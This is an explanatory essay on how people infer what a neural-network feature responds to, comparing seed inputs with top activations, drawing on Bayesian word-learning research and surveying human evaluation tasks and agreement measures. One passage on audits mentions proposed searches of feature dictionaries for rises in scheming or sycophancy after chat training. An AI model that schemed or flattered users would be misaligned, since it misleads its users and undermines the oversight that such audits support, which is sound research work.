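# How people identify what a learned feature responds to: seed examples, top activations, or both

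## Features, seed inputs and top activations

A neural network that classifies images or continues text turns its input into layers of numbers. Some of these numbers, or combinations of them, rise when the input has a particular property, such as a curved edge, a dog's head or an expression of surprise. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, call such a quantity a feature. Features don't come with names, so a person has to look at inputs that make a feature rise and work out what they share, and the answer can depend on which inputs the person sees.

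In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) found a Brazil feature in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text. It responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the flag of Argentina. They then searched for a similar feature in DINOv2, a vision model that Meta trained on images without captions, and found feature 9823, which also responded to Brazilian pictures. But the images that activated it most strongly in ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, were of lamps.

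One DINOv2 feature responds to both pictures of Rio and ImageNet pictures of lamps. The two may share a glow or a rounded outline, or they may have nothing in common. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian pictures could reasonably have labeled the feature "Brazil", and someone who had seen only the ImageNet pictures would have labeled it "lamps".

### Neurons, dictionary features and prototypes

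A feature is a function $a$ that assigns each input $x$ a number $a(x)$, called the feature's activation on $x$. The top activations in a dataset $D$ are the $k$ inputs with the largest $a(x)$. They depend on the dataset as well as the feature. ImageNet has categories for lampshades and table lamps but none for countries, so if a feature responded equally to lamps and to Brazil, its top activations in ImageNet would still tend to be lamps.

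Networks usually compute a feature separately for each patch of an image or each token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A common convention is to use the largest value for the whole input. The separate values can also be overlaid on the input as a heatmap, which marks the parts that drive the activation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) describes an image classifier that reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, computes a score for each cell, and stretches the grid back over the picture. Each cell then covers a square 32 pixels wide, so the heatmap can point to a bird's head more easily than to its eye.

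The simplest feature is a neuron, one of the numbers in a layer's output. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued that features more generally correspond to directions, meaning weighted sums of the neurons in a layer. They described neurons in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, that detect curves of roughly one radius and orientation. They also described a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A feature like this, which responds to several unrelated properties, is called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues considered whether cats and cars might share some subtle look, but the images they generated to activate the neuron as strongly as possible contained recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts rather than a blend. Those pictures have no single shared property for a viewer to find.

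Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to get around this. A sparse autoencoder is a network that researchers train to rewrite another model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If $z$ is the vector of numbers that some layer produces, the autoencoder computes

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(z - b_{\mathrm{dec}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat z = W_{\mathrm{dec}} f + b_{\mathrm{dec}},$$

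where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\|z-\hat z\|^2 + \lambda S(f)$: the rebuilt vector $\hat z$ should be close to the original, and the penalty $S$ keeps most entries of $f$ at or near zero. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature. Stevens and colleagues turned vectors of 768 numbers into 24,576 such features, and number 9823 is one of them. The hope is that each will stand for a single concept, but nothing in the training objective mentions concepts. Nor does a tidy-looking label settle the matter: *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives the case of a neuron that earlier work had marked as possibly having one meaning and that in fact activates on a very mixed set of inputs.

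A prototype is a learned feature tied to a patch of a training image. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built an image classifier, ProtoPNet, that compares parts of a new picture with its prototypes and adds up the resemblances to decide on a class. Internally a prototype is a vector $p$ in the same space as the vectors for image patches. Its activation depends on the squared distance $d^2$ between $p$ and the nearest patch of the new image. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, write it as

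$$a(x) = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

with $\epsilon$ a small constant. The closer the nearest patch, the higher the score.

### Seeds that define a feature and seeds that lead to one

A seed input is the single example through which someone found, defined or chose a feature for study. A defining seed is part of the feature's construction, whereas a discovery seed is only an input on which the feature happened to be active or important when someone looked. This difference matters to anyone who infers what a feature responds to from its seed.

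Prototypes have defining seeds. During training, as *This looks like what?* (2025) sets out, the procedure overwrites each prototype with the vector of the closest training patch. It then adjusts only the final layer, so the match survives. For the seed patch the distance is therefore zero and the activation is $\log(1/\epsilon)$, the largest value that the formula allows. Other images can tie with the seed but cannot beat it. (Ma and colleagues make such ties deliberate: they replace the point $p$ with a ball and give every training patch inside the ball the same top score, which turns one seed into several.)

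*Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025) builds a dictionary of this sort for a language model without training an autoencoder. The method runs text through the model, takes the vector at each token, and tries to rebuild it from the entries already in the dictionary. It does this by matching pursuit, which picks the entry that correlates most strongly with what remains unexplained, subtracts that entry's contribution, and repeats up to a fixed number of entries. If the squared error still exceeds a threshold, the method rescales the original vector to length one and adds it to the dictionary. Each entry is labeled with the prompt and token it came from, so the seed is the feature itself, apart from the scaling.

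The seed's activation is therefore at or near its feature's highest activation. When matching pursuit runs on the seed again, it picks the seed's own entry first, because no other entry of length one can correlate with the seed more strongly. The residual is then zero, and the activation equals the full length of the seed's vector. Another input can activate the feature more strongly on the first pick only if its vector is longer.

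Even a seed at the peak of an entry's activations can be hard to interpret. Leask and colleagues built a dictionary of 17,939 entries from layer 40 of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and discuss three that they say they cherry-picked. Entry 50 has the seed token "How" and responds to "How". Entry 16990 has the seed token "surprising", and its strong activations include a sentence about how astounding it is that goats can climb. Entry 17002 has the seed token "a", but its top activations concern offers of help, particularly with homework.

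The word "a" in that seed comes from the phrase "what sort of help a student" in an advertisement for an online homework service. The vector at a token carries information about the preceding text as well as the token itself. A vector is added to the dictionary because the existing entries reconstructed it poorly, but this doesn't identify what was unusual about it. It is also uncertain whether the entry responds to homework help. In the sample of activating texts that Leask and colleagues print, the two highest, at 2.90 and 2.45, are fragments of the same advertisement that supplied the seed. They are followed by an offer of study support at 2.35, a pitch to businesses at 2.13, and a remark about software libraries at 2.07.

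Discovery seeds come from searching in the other direction, from inputs to features. Stevens and colleagues let a user highlight patches of an image, sum the autoencoder's feature activations over those patches, and keep the few features with the largest totals. They then fetch other images that strongly activate those features. For language models, *Automated Feature Labeling with Token-Space Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) used a similar method, writing prompts about a concept of interest and inspecting the features most active on particular tokens.

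The search ranks features by how strongly they activate on one input, while a feature's top activations are the inputs that activate it most. For example, with invented numbers, a feature might reach 2 on a photograph of Rio while every other feature stays below 2. The search would return it as the strongest feature for that photograph, but the same feature may reach 9 on a photograph of a table lamp and values between 2 and 9 on thousands of others.

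A seed input may look less like the inputs that most activate a feature when people select features by importance instead of activation. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) used 559 ImageNet images as seeds and, for each of six vision models, took the three features that mattered most to the model's prediction on each image. This gave 1,677 image-feature pairs per model but only 545 to 1,305 distinct features, since some features mattered for several images. They measured importance by multiplying a feature's activation by the prediction's sensitivity to that feature. A weakly active feature can therefore outrank a strongly active one if the prediction is sensitive enough to it.

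### Feature 9823 in three displays

A person can see the seed only, the top activations only, or both. No study appears to have compared all three display conditions, and the answers below are guesses at what a sensible viewer might write.

If the seed for feature 9823 is a photograph of Rio, a viewer who has only this picture could write any of "Brazil", "a city by the sea", "steep hills" or "hazy light". A heatmap would rule some of these out. If it highlighted a hillside, for example, the sea would be a poor guess, but the viewer still couldn't tell whether the feature responds to the hill's shape or its colour.

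Viewers might instead see nine top images in place of the photograph, the number that Colin and colleagues showed their participants (together with heatmaps and a synthetic image). If all nine show lamps, most people will write "lamps", and nothing on the page would suggest Brazil. A careful viewer might wonder whether the feature responds to the lamp itself or to some part or quality of it, such as the shade or the warm light, and could check whether the nine images differ in those respects.

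A viewer who sees both the Rio seed image and the lamps among the top activations has to explain the conflict. They could label the feature "lamps" and treat Rio as a weak, accidental response. They could also look for a property that covers both, perhaps a bright rounded shape against something darker, or decide that the feature is polysemantic and give it two labels. Stevens and colleagues took the lamps as evidence against their first idea and concluded that the feature does not reliably detect Brazilian symbols. This modest conclusion is probably right, because it rejects "Brazil" without claiming that "lamps" fully describes the feature. To go further, a viewer would need the activation on the Rio photograph. Dismissing the seed is reasonable if that activation is a fifth of the value on the lamps, but not if it is nearly as high.

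The same conflict calls for a different response when the seed defines the feature. A viewer who sees only the seed for ITDA entry 17002 might write "the word 'a'", or guess at homework from the surrounding text. The top activations alone would naturally suggest offers of help. Together, they suggest that the context of the "a" matters more than the "a" itself. The viewer cannot dismiss the seed as a stray weak response, because the construction puts it at or near the top. A description that does not cover a defining seed is wrong or incomplete, though one that does not cover a discovery seed may still be good. A person who sees both kinds of example should therefore know whether the seed defines the feature or was used to find it.

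### What people do with the labels

People use a feature's label to decide how to edit a model. Stevens and colleagues encode the model's internal vectors with the autoencoder, change the value of one feature, rebuild the vectors and run the rest of the model on them. In a picture of a blue jay, they reduced a feature labelled "blue feathers", and the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. This is good evidence for the label, at least on that picture. In a street scene, they suppressed a feature that seemed to represent "car", and the van disappeared from the model's output along with the cars. Someone who took the label literally would have expected the van to stay. Similarly, an editor who had labelled feature 9823 "Brazil" from its seed might have tried to remove an association with the country and affected how the model represents lamps.

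*SCOUT* (2026), a method for editing the stored templates of face recognition systems, includes a check against this. It collects images that have a named concept and images that lack it, then ranks features by how well they separate the two sets. It then looks at each candidate's highest-activating images in the whole training corpus and discards the feature if too few of them fit the concept. Feature 9823 would fail that test for "Brazil" on ImageNet.

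Audits also depend on labels, because an auditor who searches a dictionary for worrying features reads the names and skips most of the examples. Leask and colleagues suggest comparing ITDA dictionaries from before and after a model's chat training to find changes such as an increase in scheming or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), though they leave this to later work. The entries would have their seeds as labels, so an auditor who reached entry 17002 would read "a" and move on. Names that come from the top activations carry a different risk. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became known as the Golden Gate Bridge feature. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the inputs that activate it have nothing to do with the bridge, and raises the concern that the name gives people a false sense of security.

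## How people infer a concept from one example or several

To name a feature, a person has to infer a general property from a few particular inputs. People learning a new word face much the same task, which philosophers and psychologists have studied for decades. In a well-known example from *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. O. Quine describes a listener who hears a speaker of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" in the presence of a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, a part of the rabbit, its colour or something about the whole scene. In *What Makes a Gavagai?*, Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) extend the problem to pictures, noting that a single example picture doesn't reveal which of its attributes define the concept.

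In *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) give the example of a child who hears someone call a Dalmatian named Max a "dog". The child could take the word to mean all dogs, all mammals, all Dalmatians, Max alone, all spotted things, all running things or the front half of a dog. Someone who sees only a feature's seed input faces the same ambiguity with less to help resolve it, because a word stands for something people talk about, while a feature may respond to a property that no language has a word for.

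People favour some of these meanings from the start. Psychologists have proposed that learners expect a noun to refer to whole objects rather than parts, and to kinds of things rather than to everything that is spotted or running. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, measured how far adults extend a name from a single picture. Thirty people saw pairs of pictures, an object with an invented name and an altered version of it, and rated from 1 to 7 whether both could have that name. The alterations came in up to 20 steps of increasing strength. Across 2,400 ratings, adding or removing parts lowered the scores most, followed by distorting the object's shape and coarsening the style of the picture. Changing the texture or colour had less effect. By the tenth step, average ratings for missing parts and distorted shapes had fallen below 3.

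If the same habits apply to features, people who see only a seed will tend to name the object in it. They will often agree because they share this habit, even though the seed alone doesn't determine the answer. If the feature responds to texture, they would agree on a wrong answer. Such features probably exist, since Tür and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on ImageNet relied on texture where people relied on shape. But the comparison is loose, because the participants were judging names for objects, and a person who studies a feature needn't assume that it concerns an object.

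### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum (1999), and later Tenenbaum with Thomas Griffiths (2001), described this kind of learning as a calculation with probabilities, which Xu and Tenenbaum then applied to words. The learner has a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis $h$ is a set of things that the concept might cover, and has a prior probability $P(h)$, which expresses how plausible the learner finds it before seeing any examples. After the examples $X$, Bayes' rule gives

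$$P(h \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(X \mid h')\,P(h')}.$$

The likelihood $P(X \mid h)$ depends on how the examples came about. Suppose that each one is a random draw from the true concept. If the concept covers $|h|$ things, any particular thing has a probability of $1/|h|$ on each draw, and $n$ independent draws have a probability of $1/|h|^n$. So

$$P(h \mid X) \propto \frac{P(h)}{|h|^n}$$

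for every hypothesis that contains all the examples, and zero for the rest. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle. Among the concepts that fit, smaller ones gain on larger ones, and their lead grows exponentially with the number of examples.

Suppose that in a collection of 40 animal pictures, 20 show dogs and 10 of those show Dalmatians. A learner thinks the concepts "Dalmatians", "dogs" and "animals" are equally probable. One picture of a Dalmatian fits all three, but its likelihood is 1/10 under "Dalmatians", 1/20 under "dogs" and 1/40 under "animals", a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1. After nine Dalmatians, the ratio is $4^9$ to $2^9$ to 1, or 262,144 to 512 to 1.

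| Dalmatians seen | "Dalmatians" (10) | "Dogs" (20) | "Animals" (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 3 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.001% |

Every concept that fits the first Dalmatian also fits the other eight. The extra Dalmatians are still evidence against "dogs", because nine random draws from the 20 dogs would all be Dalmatians only once in 512 tries. Varied examples can rule out the narrower concept. If one of the nine pictures shows a Labrador, the probability of "Dalmatians" drops to zero and that of "dogs" rises to 99.8%.

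The calculation also predicts how a learner will judge a new picture, by adding up the probabilities of all the concepts that include it. After one Dalmatian, a Labrador has a 43% chance of belonging and a cat has a 14% chance. After nine Dalmatians, both chances are close to zero. Judgments should therefore be graded and hesitant after one example and nearly all-or-nothing after several.

In this example, confidence in the leading concept rises from 57% after one picture to 99.8% after nine. Agreement between people depends on how they turn beliefs into answers. If everyone has the same priors and names the most probable concept, they all write "Dalmatians" after one picture, and further pictures change only their confidence. If they instead choose each concept with a probability equal to their confidence in it, two people will give the same answer 43% of the time after one picture and 99.6%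 after nine.

People may also start from different priors. After one Dalmatian, someone who initially thought "animals" eight times as probable as either of the other concepts would give "animals" 57% and "Dalmatians" 29%, disagreeing with the first learner. After nine Dalmatians, this person would also give "Dalmatians" 99.8%. Nine examples can therefore lead people with quite different priors to the same conclusion, whereas after one example they agree roughly as much as their priors do.

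These percentages are shares among the concepts that the learner considers. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that this list of concepts has to be short. A learner who found every possible set of pictures equally plausible would always prefer the set that contains exactly the examples seen so far, and would never generalise. A short list works for ordinary nouns but can fail for features. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, and few people would begin with "cats or cars" on their list. If a concept isn't on the list, no evidence can raise its probability above zero.

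### One Dalmatian against three

Xu and Tenenbaum tested the predictions on 22 students at MIT and Stanford. The students helped a puppet who spoke a foreign language. On each trial, they saw one or three photographs labeled with an invented word such as "fep", then clicked on every photograph they thought showed another fep in a set of 24. When the example was a Dalmatian, the set contained two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used a green pepper or a yellow truck. The results below are averages over all three kinds of trial, but are described using the dogs as the example.

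After seeing one Dalmatian, the students chose 96% of the other Dalmatians, 76% of the other dogs and 9% of the other animals. After three Dalmatians, they still chose 95% of the other Dalmatians, but only 16% of the other dogs and 1% of the other animals. After three different dogs, they chose 91% of the other dogs and 4% of the other animals. After three different animals, they chose 87% of the other animals. With three examples, the students settled on the narrowest familiar category that covered all three.

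The 76% figure is well above the 43% in the worked example, so equal priors describe adults badly. Adults seem to expect a new noun to mean something at the level of "dog" rather than "Dalmatian" or "animal". Xu and Tenenbaum also tested children of three and four in two further experiments with 36 participants each. From one example, the children extended the word to only 31% and 40% of the objects at that level. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults may have learned the preference from long experience of how people use words.

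The second of those experiments with children also tested whether repetition alone could explain the narrowing. The experimenter named either one object three times or three objects once each, so both groups heard the word equally often. Children who saw one object accepted 40% of the objects at the "dog" level, while those who saw three closely similar objects accepted 6%. Distinct examples evidently count for more than repeated ones. For features, this suggests that near-duplicates among the top activations provide less evidence than the same number of distinct texts would. For example, the two strongest texts for ITDA entry 17002 were fragments of one advertisement.

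Xu and Tenenbaum describe their learners as more confident after three examples, but they inferred this from sharper choices, not confidence ratings. The choices also allow a rough estimate of how often students agree. If each student has a 76% chance of accepting a given dog after seeing one Dalmatian, two students will make the same decision about that dog 64% of the time. This rises to 73% after three Dalmatians and 84% after three different dogs. Agreement improves with more examples, as the theory predicts, but far less than in the idealised case.

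Spencer and colleagues objected in 2011 that memory and perception, rather than reasoning about coincidences, might explain why people generalize more narrowly from three examples than from one. When three Dalmatians appear side by side, people can compare them, then notice and remember the details they share. *Still Suspicious* (Lewis and Frank, 2018) reports that Spencer and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures shown one at a time, for a second each. The effect disappeared and even seemed to reverse, with participants slightly more willing to accept other dogs after three Dalmatians than after one. This reversal appeared in two results, but the confidence intervals for both included zero.

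If the objection held, a grid of top activations might narrow people's descriptions simply because the pictures appear side by side. Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments, each with 50 online participants, to find out which detail of the procedure mattered. They varied whether the pictures appeared together or in sequence, whether trials with one example came before or after trials with three very similar examples, how the trials were grouped, and whether both kinds of trial used the same invented word. They measured the effect as how much acceptance of other dogs dropped from one example to three, in standard deviations.

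The effect depended on the order of the trials. In the six experiments where the single-example trials came first, it was large, between 1.1 and 1.43 standard deviations, whether people saw the pictures together or in sequence. In the six where the three-example trials came first, it was between −0.43 and 0.02. The change came mainly from the single-example trials. People who had already seen three green peppers and then saw a single green pepper were reluctant to extend its name to other peppers. Lewis and Frank attribute this to people treating the single pepper as a fourth example. A small reversal remained when the pictures appeared in sequence and the three-example trials came first, and they call their explanation for it highly speculative.

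This is good evidence that the narrowing doesn't depend on side-by-side display, at least for familiar categories. It also suggests a problem for studies that compare a seed alone with a set of top activations: participants who see a feature's top activations first and its seed later may base their answers about the seed on both. In Lewis and Frank's experiments, using a different invented word on the later trial made no difference, so giving the feature a new number may not prevent the carry-over either, but using separate groups of participants would.

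### Why top activations are not a random sample

If three examples of a concept are all Dalmatians, that is evidence against the concept being "dogs" only if whoever chose them could as easily have chosen a Labrador. Top activations don't meet this condition, because they are chosen for activating the feature most strongly.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 9 on every Dalmatian, 7 on every other dog and 0 on everything else. Its top nine images in the collection of 40 will all be Dalmatians. The same would be true of a feature that responds only to Dalmatians, so the nine images should not change the odds between the two features. A viewer who treats the images as random draws, however, will favour "Dalmatians" over "dogs" by 512 to 1. The label "Dalmatians" would then lead the viewer to expect no response to a Labrador, when the activation is actually 7 out of a maximum of 9.

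Top activations, such as these nine pictures, are good evidence of what a feature responds to most strongly, but poor evidence of the full range of things it responds to. If the feature responded equally to all dogs, with only chance deciding their order, the top nine of 20 dogs would all be Dalmatians about once in 16,800 cases. The viewer can therefore be fairly sure that the feature responds more strongly to Dalmatians than to most other dogs.

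Showing more top activations doesn't solve the problem until they include something other than Dalmatians. If the dataset has 1,000 images of Dalmatians, the 1,000 strongest activations would all suggest the same name. Viewers who apply the size principle would become more certain of that name with each image, and their agreement would grow too, even though the name is too narrow. Agreement among people who have seen the same top activations is therefore weak evidence that they have found the feature's full range.

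None of the word-learning experiments used neural network features, so the claim that viewers make this mistake is still an inference. People may be able to avoid it. Lewis and Frank mention earlier experiments which suggested that learners narrow a word's meaning only when an informative teacher chooses the examples. A viewer who understands that the images are the top of a ranking might discount the coincidence in the same way. However, a grid of pictures assembled to illustrate a feature looks a lot like a teacher's selection, and might well encourage the narrower reading. Xu and Tenenbaum say that the principle is only as rational as the assumption of random sampling, and that much depends on how readily learners give up that assumption when it doesn't apply.

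### What negative examples add

Xu and Tenenbaum stress that people can learn words from positive examples alone. Much of that ability comes from the sampling assumption, which lets a learner reject "dogs" as the meaning of "fep" without ever hearing that a Labrador is not a fep. Without the assumption, a learner can still reject a hypothesis that conflicts with an example, no matter how someone found the example. For instance, "Dalmatians only" is false if a Labrador activates the feature, and "all dogs" is false if a Labrador leaves it at zero.

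Ogata and colleagues describe how examples narrow down a concept defined by one or more attributes. After one positive picture, any attribute in it, or any combination of them, is a candidate for the concept. A negative picture rules out a candidate only if the picture has every attribute in that candidate. For example, a seed that shows a spotted dog on grass has three attributes and so gives seven candidates: spots, dog, grass, the three pairs, and all three together. If a plain brown dog indoors doesn't activate the feature, that rules out only "dog". "Spotted dog" remains a candidate because the brown dog has no spots.

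A second positive picture, of a spotted dog on a beach, eliminates the four candidates that involve grass. That leaves "spots" and "spotted dog". More pictures of spotted dogs can't eliminate either one, but a picture of a spotted cup can. If the cup activates the feature, "spotted dog" is wrong, and if it doesn't, "spots" is wrong.

The most useful negatives are therefore near misses. Most images in a large dataset hardly activate a given feature, so negatives are easy to collect, but a random one usually rules out few candidates. A picture of a lorry with no activation would rule out none of the seven in the example. Activations are also numbers rather than yes-or-no labels, so someone has to decide how low a value must be before an image counts as negative. For the feature that reaches 9 on Dalmatians and 7 on other dogs, a cutoff of 8 would make every Labrador a negative and seem to confirm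 the label "Dalmatians". Showing the viewer the Labrador with its activation would be safer.

Ogata and colleagues tested how well vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, learn a concept from one positive example and a few negatives. They generated pictures of animals that combined a shape, a surface texture and a pattern of markings, and exactly one of these attributes defined each concept. They scored the models by balanced accuracy. This is the average of the accuracy on pictures that belong to the concept and the accuracy on pictures that don't, and guessing gives 0.5.

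OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra scored 0.71 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 0.75 when they had only the labeled pictures. The scores rose to 0.89 and 0.90 when the instructions added that only one attribute mattered: shape, texture or pattern. Part of the improvement may come from a clearer task rather than better reasoning. Ogata and colleagues acknowledge that if combinations of attributes can also define a concept, the examples don't determine whether the pictures with only the target attribute belong.

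The choice of negatives also mattered. Some negatives differed from the positive picture only in the defining attribute, so one negative ruled out both wrong answers. Others ruled out only one wrong answer each, so the model had to combine them. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, scored 0.95 with the first kind and 0.72 with the second, even when it received a correct written list of every picture's attributes and so didn't have to recognise them. For the two stronger models, which worked from the pictures, the gap was about 0.02 or less. In a separate test on photographs of newly described species, accuracy generally rose with the number of negatives, and rose most when the negatives showed fairly close relatives.

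All of these scores are from models. Four human annotators took part, but only to check whether the generated pictures had the intended shape, texture and pattern. The logic of elimination also holds for human viewers, but the experiments don't measure whether people could combine several partial counterexamples or would, like the models, need a single near miss.

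## How studies test whether someone has found the concept

Since features don't come with names, researchers can't check a person's label against a correct answer. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) adds that many ordinary categories have no list of necessary and sufficient conditions, and it treats interpretability as something to measure through people's judgments. Such studies give people a task that should be easy for someone who has found the concept and hard for someone who hasn't, though some of these tasks turn out to be fairly easy for both.

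### Picking an image

In a forced-choice task, participants decide which of two new images activates the feature more strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) used the task to compare photographs with synthetic images as explanations. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) then applied it to nine vision models. In the 2023 study, the right of the screen showed nine reference images that strongly activate the feature, the left showed nine that activate it least, and the middle showed the two new images. Participants chose one of the two and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

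The feature's score is the share of participants who answer correctly, and guessing gives 50% on average. In the study by Zimmermann and colleagues, 30 people judged each feature. If all 30 guessed, at least 20 would be right about 5% of the time, so a score of 67% for a single feature is weak evidence that anyone understood it. Averages over many features vary much less by chance.

The difficulty depends on the query images. In the easiest version, one query comes from the very top of the feature's ranking and the other from the very bottom. Researchers can make the task harder by choosing queries with less extreme activations while keeping the same reference images.

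In an intruder task, the participant sees no query image, only a small set of examples, and has to find the one that doesn't activate the same feature as the rest. De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, used this task with 72 people to compare their image classifier, LCBM, with an earlier one called BotCL. Both models learn concepts without human labels. Each person answered 18 questions, nine about each model. The questions covered three tasks and used the images that most strongly activated each learned concept.

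In the intruder questions, participants saw five images and could also answer "None", which always counted as wrong. Admitting to seeing no pattern therefore scored worse than guessing among the images, which would be right 20% of the time. In another set of questions, participants saw four images of one concept and chose which of several further images belonged with them. The wrong options came from the same model's other concepts. Participants did better with LCBM than with BotCL on both kinds of question. The largest differences De Santis and colleagues found were 25% for finding the intruder and 64% for completing the set.

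One of their sample questions shows how a person can find the intruder without finding the concept. The intruder is the only bird among the five images and also the only animal with a black coat. A participant who thinks the concept excludes birds and one who thinks it excludes black animals will both choose it, so the score doesn't distinguish between the two interpretations.

The task also works with text. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed 42 people sets of four passages with the relevant words highlighted. They compared four methods of extracting concepts on seven collections of text. Guessing would give 25% accuracy, and people's accuracy ranged from 35% for one method on citations in scientific papers to 90% for another on film reviews.

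### Naming, pointing and predicting

In a naming task, participants write down what the feature responds to. De Santis and colleagues asked participants for one or two words, or "no pattern" if they couldn't find a name. In Colin and colleagues' study of six vision models, participants wrote a short sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Naming comes closest to what people do when they label features in practice, and it has no answer options that could reveal the concept. But it's harder to score, since two good answers may share no words.

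Naming also depends on having a word for the property. A viewer might see exactly which curve or texture a feature responds to and still struggle to describe it. A pointing task avoids this problem. Colin and colleagues showed participants the explanation of a feature and then a new image, and participants clicked where they thought the feature would be active.

The score depends on the heatmap value at the place they clicked. Let $p$ be the share of the image's pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and let $m$ be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

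$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{m} & \text{if } p < m,\\[2mm] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Suppose a feature is active in one small region, so 70% of the pixels fall below the average. A click at the 85th percentile then scores 0.75, and one at the 35th percentile scores 0.25.

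Random clicks on this image would score $0.75 - 0.5m$ on average, which here is 0.40, not the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues describe as the chance level. People also don't click at random. Many would click on the main object, which would earn a good score whenever the feature is active there, though the instructions warned participants that the feature need not concern the main object. A better check would be to collect clicks from people who had seen no explanation of the feature.

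The heatmap only estimates where the feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, each model's typical score fell by between 0.06 and 0.14. The larger of the two models trained on labelled images stayed first, but the smaller dropped from second to fourth of the six.

The most demanding task is to predict a feature's activations on new inputs. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) gave this task to 21 people, using two features from a sparse autoencoder applied to DINOv2's internal vectors for photographs of birds. For each feature, participants first saw five of the top images, each divided into a grid of 16 patches. Each patch had a score of 0, 1 or 2 for low, medium or high activation, and participants wrote down the concept they thought explained the scores. They then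 predicted the patch scores for ten new images, five with high activations and five chosen at random, which made 160 predictions per feature. Participants took 25 minutes on average to complete both features.

The score for each feature is the Pearson correlation between the predicted activations $\hat a_i$ and the true ones $a_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})(a_i - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i - \bar{\hat a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}}.$$

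Bars mark averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and close to 0 if the two are unrelated. Adding the same amount to every prediction doesn't change the correlation, so a person who writes 1 for every true 0 and 2 for every true 1 still gets a perfect score.

Most participants worked out that one feature responded to branches and the other to water. They did less well at prediction, with an average correlation of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water. The correlations also varied a lot from person to person, with a standard deviation of 0.31 for water. Google's Gemma, which worked from written captions of the patches, reached 0.66 and 0.88, so the participants' lower scores weren't simply due to the features being unpredictable.

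The gap between naming and predicting makes sense because a person can tell from the label "water" which patches should be active, but not how strongly. One participant also wrote that the activation grew with more pronounced waves, and a person needs that kind of detail to choose between a 1 and a 2. Detail also seems to have helped on the six of the 20 test images where the feature was inactive in every patch. Chiaburu and colleagues looked at these images separately because a correlation is undefined when all the true values are the same. Seven people recognised all or nearly all of them as inactive, and those seven had generally written more detailed descriptions than the rest.

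These results come from 16 of the 21 people, because Chiaburu and colleagues left out those whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague, such as "I don't know". The averages therefore cover only people who had found something definite to say, and they probably overstate how well a typical viewer would predict. The study also tested only two features, both easy to put into words, so it is weak evidence about features in general.

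### Measuring agreement

If two people sort images into "activates the feature" and "doesn't", the simplest measure of agreement is the share of images on which they give the same answer. They would agree on some images even if both were guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two people agree on 70% of the images and chance would give 50%, kappa is $(0.70 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.40$.

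The chance level depends on how often each person uses each answer. Most images hardly activate a given feature, so suppose both people answer "doesn't" for 90% of the images. They would agree by chance on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them. An observed agreement of 85% is well above the 70% in the first example, but it gives a kappa of only 0.17.

The same rescaling helps compare accuracy between tasks with different guessing rates. In the study by Sun and colleagues, where guessing gives 25%, the intruder scores of 35% and 90% become 0.13 and 0.87. A forced-choice score of 90% becomes 0.80, because guessing gets half the answers right.

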